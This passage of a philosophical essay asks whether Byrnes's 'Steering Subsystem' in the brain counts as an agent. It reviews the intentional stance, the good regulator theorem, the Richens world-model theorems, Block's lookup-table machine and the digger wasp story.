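By these conditions a thermostat is not an agent. Its manufacturer decided which parts belong to it, its owner set it to 20 degrees, and it loses nothing if the room freezes. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who described a living thing's identity as "owned by, not loaned to" it. The hypothalamus probably isn't an agent either. Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes that keep one another going, and the hypothalamus would soon die without the heart and lungs, so the network seems to be the whole animal.

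*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) restates the same conditions in a way that can make them look much easier to meet. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A thermostat can meet these conditions because it has a casing, operates the switch, has a set point, and responds to the temperature. It had failed the earlier version because it does not produce its own boundary or its own norm, and the restatement drops both requirements.

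*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) excludes thermostats for a different reason. It sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems have no memory and map inputs directly to outputs. Class II systems have internal states but transform their inputs by a fixed rule. Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own earlier activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Thermostats, even those that adjust their own thresholds, fall into Class I along with simple reflexes.

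This classification has a flaw. In a Class I system, we should be able to work out the input from the output, apart from some noise. But if we know only that the heater is on, we can't tell whether the room is at 12 degrees or 19. Perhaps for this reason, the paper also lists one type of on/off thermostat under Class II. The thermostat fails in either class, so the flaw doesn't change the verdict.

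The Steering Subsystem is a harder case for this account. Kagan and colleagues suggest Class II for the processing behind one form of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they do not consciously see. The superior colliculus is part of that pathway. But the colliculus can realign its maps when an animal wears prism glasses, and a system belongs to the highest class that any of its processing reaches. So the Steering Subsystem may well meet a condition that thermostats fail, depending on whether realigning the maps changes the rule or only the state. As we have seen, there is more than one way to distinguish the two.

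### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

Daniel Dennett holds that whether a system has beliefs and desires is an objective fact, but one that we can see only by describing the system in a certain way. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Two of these are the physical stance, in which we work from the thing's composition and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that it will work as designed. The design stance lets anyone tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery.

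To take the intentional stance toward a thing, we decide to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its experience, and then what it ought to want. We predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. A chess player reasons this way when she expects the computer to leave her knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it. Dennett also applies the strategy to clams and thermostats, and an electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground.

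Dennett holds that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs. We can adopt the stance toward anything, but whether our predictions come true depends on how the system behaves.

One objection is that whether someone has beliefs would seem to depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who knew enough physics could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs, and to them we would be no more believers than a thermostat is. In a reply reprinted in *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that the Martians would be missing "something perfectly objective", namely patterns in human behavior that can be described only from this stance. Suppose a woman has run out of milk. She might walk to the shop, cycle there, or send her son.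 These events have little in common physically, and the Martians would have to calculate each one separately. But they all get her milk, and they have that in common whether or not any Martian notices.

Not every pattern is worth describing, though. *Real Patterns* compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which Dennett counts as real because they are "good abstract objects", even though they are not pieces of matter. His lost sock centre, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is also well defined, but it has no use in science.

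Many philosophers think that successful prediction is not enough to make a system an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it contains the right internal states with the right content. Explicit goals in Byrnes's sense are internal states of this sort. Predicting the hypothalamus very well by supposing that it had goals would therefore not show that it represents future outcomes and uses them to choose what to do. The hypothalamus could meet Dennett's criterion for agency without contradicting Byrnes's factual claim.

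### McCarthy's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) defends ascribing beliefs to thermostats. He argues that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, and sometimes necessary if we want to express briefly what we know about its state. Even if we have a program's entire code, we may be unable to observe its current state, or a full simulation may be far too slow. It is then useful to say, for example, that the program believes the printer is out of paper. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for thermostats, because we know exactly how they work, but it is most useful for systems we understand poorly.

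The philosopher John Searle found it ridiculous to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle thought that a theory of the mind should explain how people differ from thermostats, and that a theory on which both have beliefs fails to explain that difference.

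McCarthy proposed ascribing mental qualities to machines one at a time. If we ask only whether a machine has a mind, and define a mind as having most human qualities, the answer will be no and we will learn nothing. Someone can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold without claiming that it is conscious or knows what a room is. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy also argues that concepts like belief are meaningful only in approximate theories, and that demanding that they apply precisely in every possible state of the world destroys them for no good reason.

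This is a fair reply to Searle, but it makes beliefs in McCarthy's sense too weak to count against Byrnes's view. If a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding anything about rooms, then a circuit in the hypothalamus can believe that the body is short of salt without understanding anything about bodies. Byrnes could accept that the circuit has such beliefs and still deny that the Steering Subsystem understands the world.

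### Weighing goals against rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent by saying what it is trying to achieve. Any system can be described both ways, so they ask which description makes its behavior more probable.

Orseau and colleagues begin with three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is best described as a device, since supposing that it wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "start heating if it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is more like an agent. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the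 board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead, so it is entirely reactive. But describing it as a device would take an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves quite well. So there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward an input-output machine.

The experiments use a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead. If it is an agent, it has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually makes a best move toward it, with an unknown error rate ε.

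Suppose the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line through empty cells, and each step is the unique best move toward the red balloon. An agent with that goal would make ten correct moves in a row with probability (1 − ε)^10. Since ε could be anything from 0 to 1, we average over all its values and get 1/11. Red is only one of four equally likely goals, so we multiply by a quarter:

P(path | agent) = 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44

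This ignores the small amount that the other three goals would add.

For the device, all ten steps take place in the same situation, with an empty cell ahead and a last move in the same direction. We don't know the device's rule, so at first each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. After the triangle has gone straight once, we raise the probability that it will do so again to 2/5, then to 3/6, and so on:

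P(path | device) = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286

If we thought at the start that agents and devices were equally likely, then

P(agent | path) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

The agent description does better because it leaves less to learn. Once we suppose the triangle wants the red balloon, we know which way it should go and have to learn only how reliably it goes that way. A single wrong turn at the tenth step would have made the two probabilities 1/1320 and 1/2860, and the probability of an agent would have fallen to about 0.68.

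Suppose the triangle goes once around a square room, keeping to the wall. On each side it goes straight four times and turns once, taking 20 steps in eight different situations. The device probability is 1/35 for each straight stretch and 1/4 for each turn, or about 1 in 384 million for the whole path. For the agent, suppose half the steps are the unique best move toward any given balloon and the other half are mistakes. The agent probability is then about 1 in 229 billion, so the path is roughly 600 times more probable if the triangle is a device than if it is an agent. A rule to turn whenever there is a wall ahead covers everything the triangle does, so there is no need to say that it wants to avoid walls.

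The table gives results from the actual experiments. Each cost is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a path whose cost is 1 lower is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
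| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing goals along the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Most of these results match common sense. The odds are about 100 billion to one that the wall-follower is a device. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to reach a balloon in such a difficult spot. Random moves fit both descriptions badly, and the device description is more likely, but has a probability of only 0.92.

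For the path with a change of goals, Orseau and colleagues got the agent cost of 30.30 by allowing agents to switch targets on the way. If agents have to keep a single goal, the cost rises to 92.14 and the device description is favored by about a trillion to one. So an observer watching the same movements can be almost certain that the triangle is an agent, or almost certain that it is not, depending on what the observer assumed about agents beforehand.

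The result for the straight path also depends heavily on the assumptions. A ball rolling toward the red balloon would get the same 0.87, since these devices have no built-in tendency to keep going. We could add that tendency, or we could consider every rule a computer could follow, giving shorter rules more weight. But then any agent can be rewritten as a device with a fixed amount of extra length, so the agent description can never have a large advantage. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising rules that take a long time to compute. They recognise that this could make everything look like an agent, because their method does not penalise agents for time spent planning, so they propose a handicap for agents. They call the resulting probability subjective, and it depends on choices like these.

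### A goal for every system

A more general problem with detecting agents from their behavior is that, for any deterministic system, we can attribute some goal and some beliefs about its surroundings that make its actual behavior the only optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the full mathematical treatment.

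A system counts as perfectly rational if we suppose it believes that it must do exactly what it does and that any departure will permanently ruin its chances. This makes a thermostat perfectly rational, even a broken one that never turns off the heater. McGregor and colleagues describe this result as a kind of no-go theorem, because it means we can't pick out agents by some special way they behave. They present it as a challenge to approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues.

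The challenge can be met, at least partly. Orseau and colleagues accept that every system can be described as an agent, and they ask how probable that description is. To state the goal in the trick, we have to list everything the system does, so the statement of the goal is no shorter than the device description. But "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter than AlphaGo's list of numbers. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the trick would help to explain a real agent. They say their framework lacks a way to tell which attributions are better, and they suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can remember or compute.

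Their work also shows how hard it is to separate goals from beliefs. Suppose a system wants to succeed at least once, and there is a 90 percent chance that it already has without knowing it. If it has, action A would produce a second success. If it hasn't, action B would produce the first. The system should choose B, because its choice makes no difference if it has already succeeded. This behavior fits a system that knows the odds and cares only about succeeding once, but it also fits a system that is convinced it has failed so far.

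In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) examine when a system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP, a standard kind of mathematical problem in which a decision-maker has to act without seeing everything that matters. They check whether the system's internal states change as beliefs about the hidden facts should, and whether it acts optimally on those beliefs. This is closer to Byrnes's question than a test of outward behavior is, but McGregor and colleagues note that there is usually more than one reasonable way to treat a system as an agent.

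### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that agency is always relative to a frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments about what to count. They argue that each of their four conditions depends on one:

- **Boundary.** A person holding a stick might or might not include the stick, depending on what they are doing with it. Likewise, we could draw the boundary around the thermostat's switch alone or include the heater.
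- **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test.
- **Goal.** A rock can be said to have the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock". To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.
- **Adaptation.** A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same. It adapts if we count changes in output, and it doesn't if we count only changes in the rule.

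Abel and colleagues argue for their view philosophically and leave a formal proof for later. Kagan and colleagues object that the view makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It does, but Abel and colleagues would accept that. The objection counts against them only if we already know that agency is objective.

Barandiaran and colleagues argued that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer to draw it, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the argument, and Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in how a system maintains itself. The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that observers make things into agents. It is less of a problem for the claim that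 we need a convention to classify things as agents, since we can apply a convention to ourselves without someone else classifying us first.

It may be possible to find an entity's boundaries without relying on an observer's purposes. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living organisms fit this proposal well, because half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Biehl points out that soap bubbles have the property too, so not every entity is an agent. He does not try to define what it means for an entity to pursue a goal, and the case of the Steering Subsystem depends mainly on that condition.

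Even if every verdict about agency is relative to a frame, the choice of frame need not be arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the ground, the speed is fixed. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats agency this way. Its definition depends on what counts as outside the system and on how far ahead we look, yet the paper denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because we can compare systems under the same choices. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary but also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One principle they suggest, which comes from Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

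### Predicting a brain

Byrnes's claim is false under some definitions of an agent and some choices of system boundary. The Steering Subsystem is a simple reflex agent in Russell and Norvig's sense, and if we extend the boundary to include natural selection, the larger system passes the causal adaptation test. Neither fact contradicts what he says about how the circuits work. If we follow Dennett, we should instead ask whether treating the Steering Subsystem as an agent helps us predict the brain better.

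For a single circuit, the choice of description may make little difference. Someone who supposes that a temperature circuit wants the body at 37 degrees will correctly predict shivering in the cold and sweating in the heat, and so will someone who knows the circuit's input-output rule. Like the thermostat, this is a borderline case, and it would be fussy to call the first person mistaken.

The agent description might seem to suit the Steering Subsystem as a whole. Byrnes compares the subsystem to business logic, with a long list of separate reactions to sugar, looming shadows, shortages of salt and much else. "It wants the animal to survive and breed" is far shorter. A shorter description was the reason for treating AlphaGo's network as an agent, and that network is an input-output machine too. If the short description predicted the subsystem's behaviour as well as "it wants to win" predicts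 the network's, Byrnes's comparison would be a weak objection to calling the subsystem an agent.

But the short description does much worse in unfamiliar cases. Under Dennett's method, we credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available. A person who has read that a sweetener contains no calories still finds it sweet. If the Steering Subsystem wanted to keep her fed and knew what she knows, it ought to stop rewarding her for drinking it. We could add that it doesn't know about sweeteners, then contraceptives, then debts, but each addition lengthens the description, which may end up no shorter than the list of reactions. This comparison is informal, since nobody has carried out Orseau and colleagues' calculation for a hypothalamus, but it suggests that the agent description is of only limited use.

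Which description is more useful also depends on what we want to predict. For a biologist asking how innate reactions will change over thousands of generations, survival and reproduction may be the best guide. Byrnes is concerned with one brain during one lifetime, where the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. In his surgery example, an agent that wanted to stay as it was would resist the plan, whereas a circuit that receives only a scorecard would go along with it if the scores were good. How we define "agent" doesn't affect which of these happens.

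Treating some of the Steering Subsystem's circuits as having modest goals, such as keeping the body warm, can help predict what they do, so the claim that the subsystem is not an agent does not hold under every useful description. Byrnes's more specific claim holds up better. If his model is correct, attributing beliefs about surgery or debt to these circuits will not predict their behavior well under any description. Expanding the system to include the cortex would give it such beliefs, but it would then be most of the person's brain.

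## Whether an agent must have a model of the world

Byrnes starts from the premise that an agent with goals must understand something of the world. Whether this is true depends on how much understanding the premise requires. A thermometer has a state that varies with the temperature, and if that were enough, almost everything would understand something. A driver who knows that her car will take longer to stop on ice understands more, because she can predict what would happen if she braked now or later. Someone who has the concept of debt understands still more, because he can use it to reason about mortgages, bankrupt governments and friends who never pay for lunch.

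A system can have some of these abilities and lack others. A chess program accurately predicts the results of its moves, but it can't use the concept of a queen to think about anything outside the game. The term "world model" doesn't specify which ability is meant. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers apply it to models that predict how an environment changes, to video generators, and to learned simulators. The ability most relevant to agency is predicting the results of different actions.

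Byrnes's examples, such as debts and admired colleagues, are mostly about concepts. But requiring concepts that an agent can use in general reasoning might exclude newborn babies and a rat that has learned its way through a maze. Thermometers would qualify if the premise required only an internal state that correlates with something in the world. The version worth testing is that an agent needs a world model that predicts the results of its actions. Several researchers have tried to prove something like this.

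### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that an agent must have a model of the world is a 1970 paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to keep its owner alive.

In their setup, the state S of a system and the action R of a regulator together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy:

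H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. Suppose a room starts out cold half the time and warm half the time. Heating the cold room makes it comfortable, and leaving the heater off keeps the warm room comfortable. If a regulator always does the right thing, the room always ends up comfortable and the entropy is 0. If it fails to heat the cold room one time in ten, the room ends up comfortable 95 percent of the time and cold 5 percent of the time, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits.

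Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state, so its action is a function of that state, R = h(S). Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. By favouring the action whose outcome is already more common overall, it could make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so it was not one of the best. If a best regulator does mix actions in some state, they must all lead to the same outcome, so a simpler regulator that always takes one of them does equally well.

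"Model" therefore means much less here than it seems to. The rule "heat if cold, don't if warm" is a model of the room in this sense, but nobody could use it to predict how hot the room would get if the heater stayed on all night. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some regulators are just as good without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function h can be constant. A roof, which keeps the rain out by doing the same thing in all weather, would then count as a model of the weather. Low entropy also does not guarantee success, since the temperature of a room that is always freezing has an entropy of 0. More than 1,700 works have cited the theorem, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still debate whether it shows what its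 title claims.

An example from Conant and Ashby shows that a fixed mapping can produce a response that looks like foresight. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if icy air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold and its blood temperature rises without falling first. A connection from the skin to the muscles would be enough to produce this effect.

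### Assigning beliefs to a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, but they use a different notion of a model. In their sense, a system has a model if an observer can assign it beliefs that change consistently as it acts and senses.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls to 20 degrees and off when it reaches 23. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. Once this cycle is established, the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees at the start of each minute with the heater on, and at 21, 22 or 23 at the start of each minute with it off. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is between 20 and 22 degrees when the heater is on, and between 21 and 23 when it is off.

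These beliefs change as they should. Someone who thought the room was between 20 and 22 degrees, and knew the heater was on, would expect it to be between 21 and 23 a minute later. If the sensor then reads 23, the thermostat switches off, and its new state corresponds to the belief that the room is between 21 and 23 degrees. This belief is true but less precise than the reading, which Virgo and colleagues allow because a system may forget details it doesn't need. If the owner wants the room between 19 and 25 degrees, every temperature that the thermostat "considers possible" is acceptable.

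Virgo and colleagues prove that if a system can keep things within some desired range indefinitely, given a suitable starting point, then an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment according to which it always meets its goal. The converse also holds. The theorem applies both to a thermostat that regulates a room and to an animal that regulates its own body temperature.

On this reading the premise is true of every successful regulator, but it rules out little. Even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so its belief is always that "things are as they should be and will stay that way". Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. They place many systems between these extremes but offer no measure of how trivial a model is. The thermostat, with its two beliefs,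 is close to the doorstop. A temperature circuit in the hypothalamus would have a model for the same reason, but that would not tell us whether it can predict anything.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Other theorems apply to agents that do more than keep a quantity steady. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that faces changes in its environment, such as a change in where the cheese usually is. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as the best possible policy across a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what in its environment. If the agent always acts optimally, the model is exact.

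This result fits well with the causal adaptation test. A system that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a good deal about causes. But a system could adapt to one particular change while having learned almost nothing else.

Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The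 agent can make mistakes, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7, and we want to find out that number from the robot. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

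- Press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should choose the more likely result. If k is 6, it should press blue, because the chance of more than six openings is 0.65. If k is 7, it should press red, because the chance of at most seven is 0.62. For a perfect robot, a switch from blue to red at 7 means the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at 70, which puts the probability between 0.69 and 0.71. We can repeat this for every action and every state to build a complete model, and we need to see only the robot's first move each time.

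A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ of a probability p still satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, since each push takes two steps and the button takes one. With δ = 0.1, the estimate for the door is then within about 0.15 of the true probability. A hundred pushes make a goal of depth 201, and the error falls to at most 0.05. At depth 201, the estimate would be within 0.15 even for a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. So an agent that can handle long sequences of steps must have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

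Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The original theorem assumes the agent can observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't, and proves that less general agents also carry enough information for a model.

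These theorems concern only the agent's policy. They show that the policy contains the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues note that the agent need not use that information to plan. The theorems also don't apply to a system that can't take on different goals. Nobody can instruct a brainstem circuit to press red if it expects at most seven openings, so the theorems don't cover it, however well it does its job.

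### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, about agents whose goals all concern the result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal for all these goals even if we can learn nothing about any particular probability from its policy.

To act optimally, the agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal. Suppose its goal is to turn on a light, and it has two equally reliable switches. Always pressing the left one is optimal whether both switches work 99 percent or 1 percent of the time, so someone who sees the agent press it can't tell how likely the light is to come on. With goals that take more steps, the agent would have to compare uncertain sequences, and its choices would begin to reveal how likely each step was.

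Many hardwired reactions seem to need no more than this. When a dark shape expands overhead, a mouse's brainstem has to make it run. Running is the right reaction whether it would save the mouse nine times in ten or only one time in ten, as long as staying put is worse. The circuit doesn't need to represent these odds or where the mouse will end up. A reflex that works well is therefore no evidence of a world model, nor is it evidence against one, because the theorem shows only that a short-sighted circuit can do without one.

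A circuit that does no forecasting can still have lasting benefits. Byrnes's enzyme switch, for example, helps an animal digest its next meal, although a learned predictor does all the forecasting.

The second theorem also creates a problem for Byrnes's premise. The one-step agent can choose the best action for any immediate goal we give it. This makes it much more flexible than a reflex, and many people would call it an agent, yet it doesn't need a world model. Knowing which action is best for each goal might count as understanding something of the world, but by that standard a reflex might understand something too, since it produces the right action for at least one situation.

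The premise is more defensible if it is restricted to agents that can pursue many different goals over several steps. Richens and colleagues have proved a version of it for such agents, which include people. If Byrnes means that the Steering Subsystem is not an agent in the way a person is, its lack of a world model is a strong reason to agree. But the restricted premise doesn't rule out simpler agents or settle whether the hypothalamus is one.

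### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students at MIT began building robots that had no central model of their surroundings. In his essay "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again doesn't need to store a description of what it saw. Richens and colleagues summarise his view as the claim that all intelligent behavior can arise from loops of perception and action.

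Brooks built his robots from layers of simple behaviors. In an early one, the lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. A later robot called Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal that a can was in front of it, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

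For most purposes, "it wants cans" would have been a good description of Herbert. But Herbert had only one job, and nobody could have asked it to fetch a can from the second office only if the first had none. It therefore isn't a counterexample to the theorem about general agents, which applies only to agents that are competent at many goals.

Richens and colleagues grant that engineers have since built quite general agents without explicit world models, which seems to support Brooks, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models during training. Brooks was right that a system can act competently even if its designers give it no central model. If the system becomes general enough, though, its policy will contain the information that such a model would hold.

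### A conversation from a stored table

A much cruder design could, in principle, do far more than Herbert. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Programmers have written a sensible reply to everything a person could type first, then to everything the person could type next, and so on. The machine looks up the conversation so far in a table of these replies and types the one stored there. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would sound like an intelligent person.

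The table would be huge even for a very short exchange. Suppose the person types ten words at a time from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible opening messages is

10,000^10 = 10^40

The table needs a reply to each of them, including the nonsensical ones, because the person might use those to test the machine. The machine always gives the same reply to the same history, so its own sentences don't add to the count. There are 10^80 possible histories after two messages from the person, or roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, and 10^120 after three.

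In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) allows the person 500 characters per message. With 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7 × 10^988 possible messages. If the person has to use mostly common words, the number falls to about 3 × 10^367. An hour might contain fifty exchanges, so the number of possible hour-long conversations would have more than 18,000 digits.

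Block can accept all this, because he claims only that the machine is possible in principle. But the calculation matters for brains. The human genome has about three billion letters and can store about six billion bits, so natural selection can't have built such a table into the brainstem. The genome could encode reactions to sugar and expanding shadows, but not to every situation that could arise from a person's debts. A system that copes with such a variety of situations needs a more compact way to work out what to do, such as a world model.

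### Whose intelligence the table shows

Block thinks the intelligence behind the machine's replies belongs to its programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man seems brilliant to anyone who doesn't know he is copying.

One objection is that this would mean every intelligent program only exhibits the intelligence of its programmers. Block replies that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems. Its answers would then be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did much to produce it.

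McDermott argues that the table need not have human authors. Suppose programmers had a program that modelled a human mind. They could turn it into a table by applying automatic rewriting rules, like those that make ordinary programs run faster, without anyone having to think of the pun. McDermott concludes that if we would credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too.

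McDermott's argument makes it harder to dismiss the table just because it is a table. Still, the rewriting process or the original program must have found the good replies before the conversation began. Block's view can accommodate this, because the table would show the intelligence of whatever produced it, whether or not that was a person.

The same question arises about agency if a robot is controlled by a table that lists actions instead of replies, with an entry for every possible goal and history. Richens and colleagues could recover a world model from this table, because their method uses only the policy and ignores how the system computes it. If someone told the robot that the shop had moved, it would go to the new address, provided that the table had an entry for that news. Judged by its behavior, the robot would seem to be an agent with a model of the world, but it doesn't compare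 possible results when it runs. Anyone who thinks an agent must make that comparison itself will attribute the agency to whoever or whatever filled in the table.

This answer works less well for hardwired circuits. The circuits that make mice run from hawks spread because mice that had them survived more often, not because a programmer worked out that mice should run. If such a circuit isn't an agent, there may be no agent behind it either, unless natural selection counts as one, as it can under the causal test.

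### The story of the digger wasp

The standard example of competence without understanding is the digger wasp Sphex. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, and then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the check, she brings it back to the entrance and checks again. In the popular version of the story, this can go on forever, and on one occasion she repeated the check forty times. Daniel Dennett used the story in his books for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine.

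In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found it badly one-sided. Cognitive scientists took it from a 1963 book on the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge's likely source was *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which reports forty repetitions in an experiment by the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The same paragraph adds that George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment with an American Sphex, and that after they had moved her prey several times, she dragged it straight into the burrow. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

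Fabre's own results, from 1879, were mixed. Wasps in one colony kept checking the burrow for as long as he continued the trials. In another colony, after two or three trials, a wasp took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it directly into the burrow, and her neighbours eventually did the same. A third colony behaved like the first. Fabre decided that the flexible wasps were the exception, which suited his view that God had given insects fixed instincts.

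Later studies also found both patterns. In the 1930s and early 1940s the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends got a related species to repeat the routine up to twenty times before it gave up the check. In 1959 Walter Teschner found that another species stopped after three or four. He pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so it isn't always pointless. The largest test that Keijzer describes is from 1985, when Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different places each:

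| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all fifteen times | 12 |
| Dragged the prey in without completing the series | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

Brockmann thought going back into the nest was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backward. If she was right, even the twelve persistent wasps were following a sensible rule in an unusual situation created by an experimenter.

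Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept repeating the wasp story. It suited both those who think minds are fundamentally different from mechanisms and those who think human minds are mechanisms too. It also seems to affect our intuitive judgment of whether something is an agent. In one psychological experiment, moving shapes that normally looked alive stopped looking alive when the viewer could start the display at will. Similarly, a wasp may stop seeming like an agent once we learn that someone can make it repeat its behavior on demand. That reaction could also mislead us about brain circuits that an experimenter can switch on.

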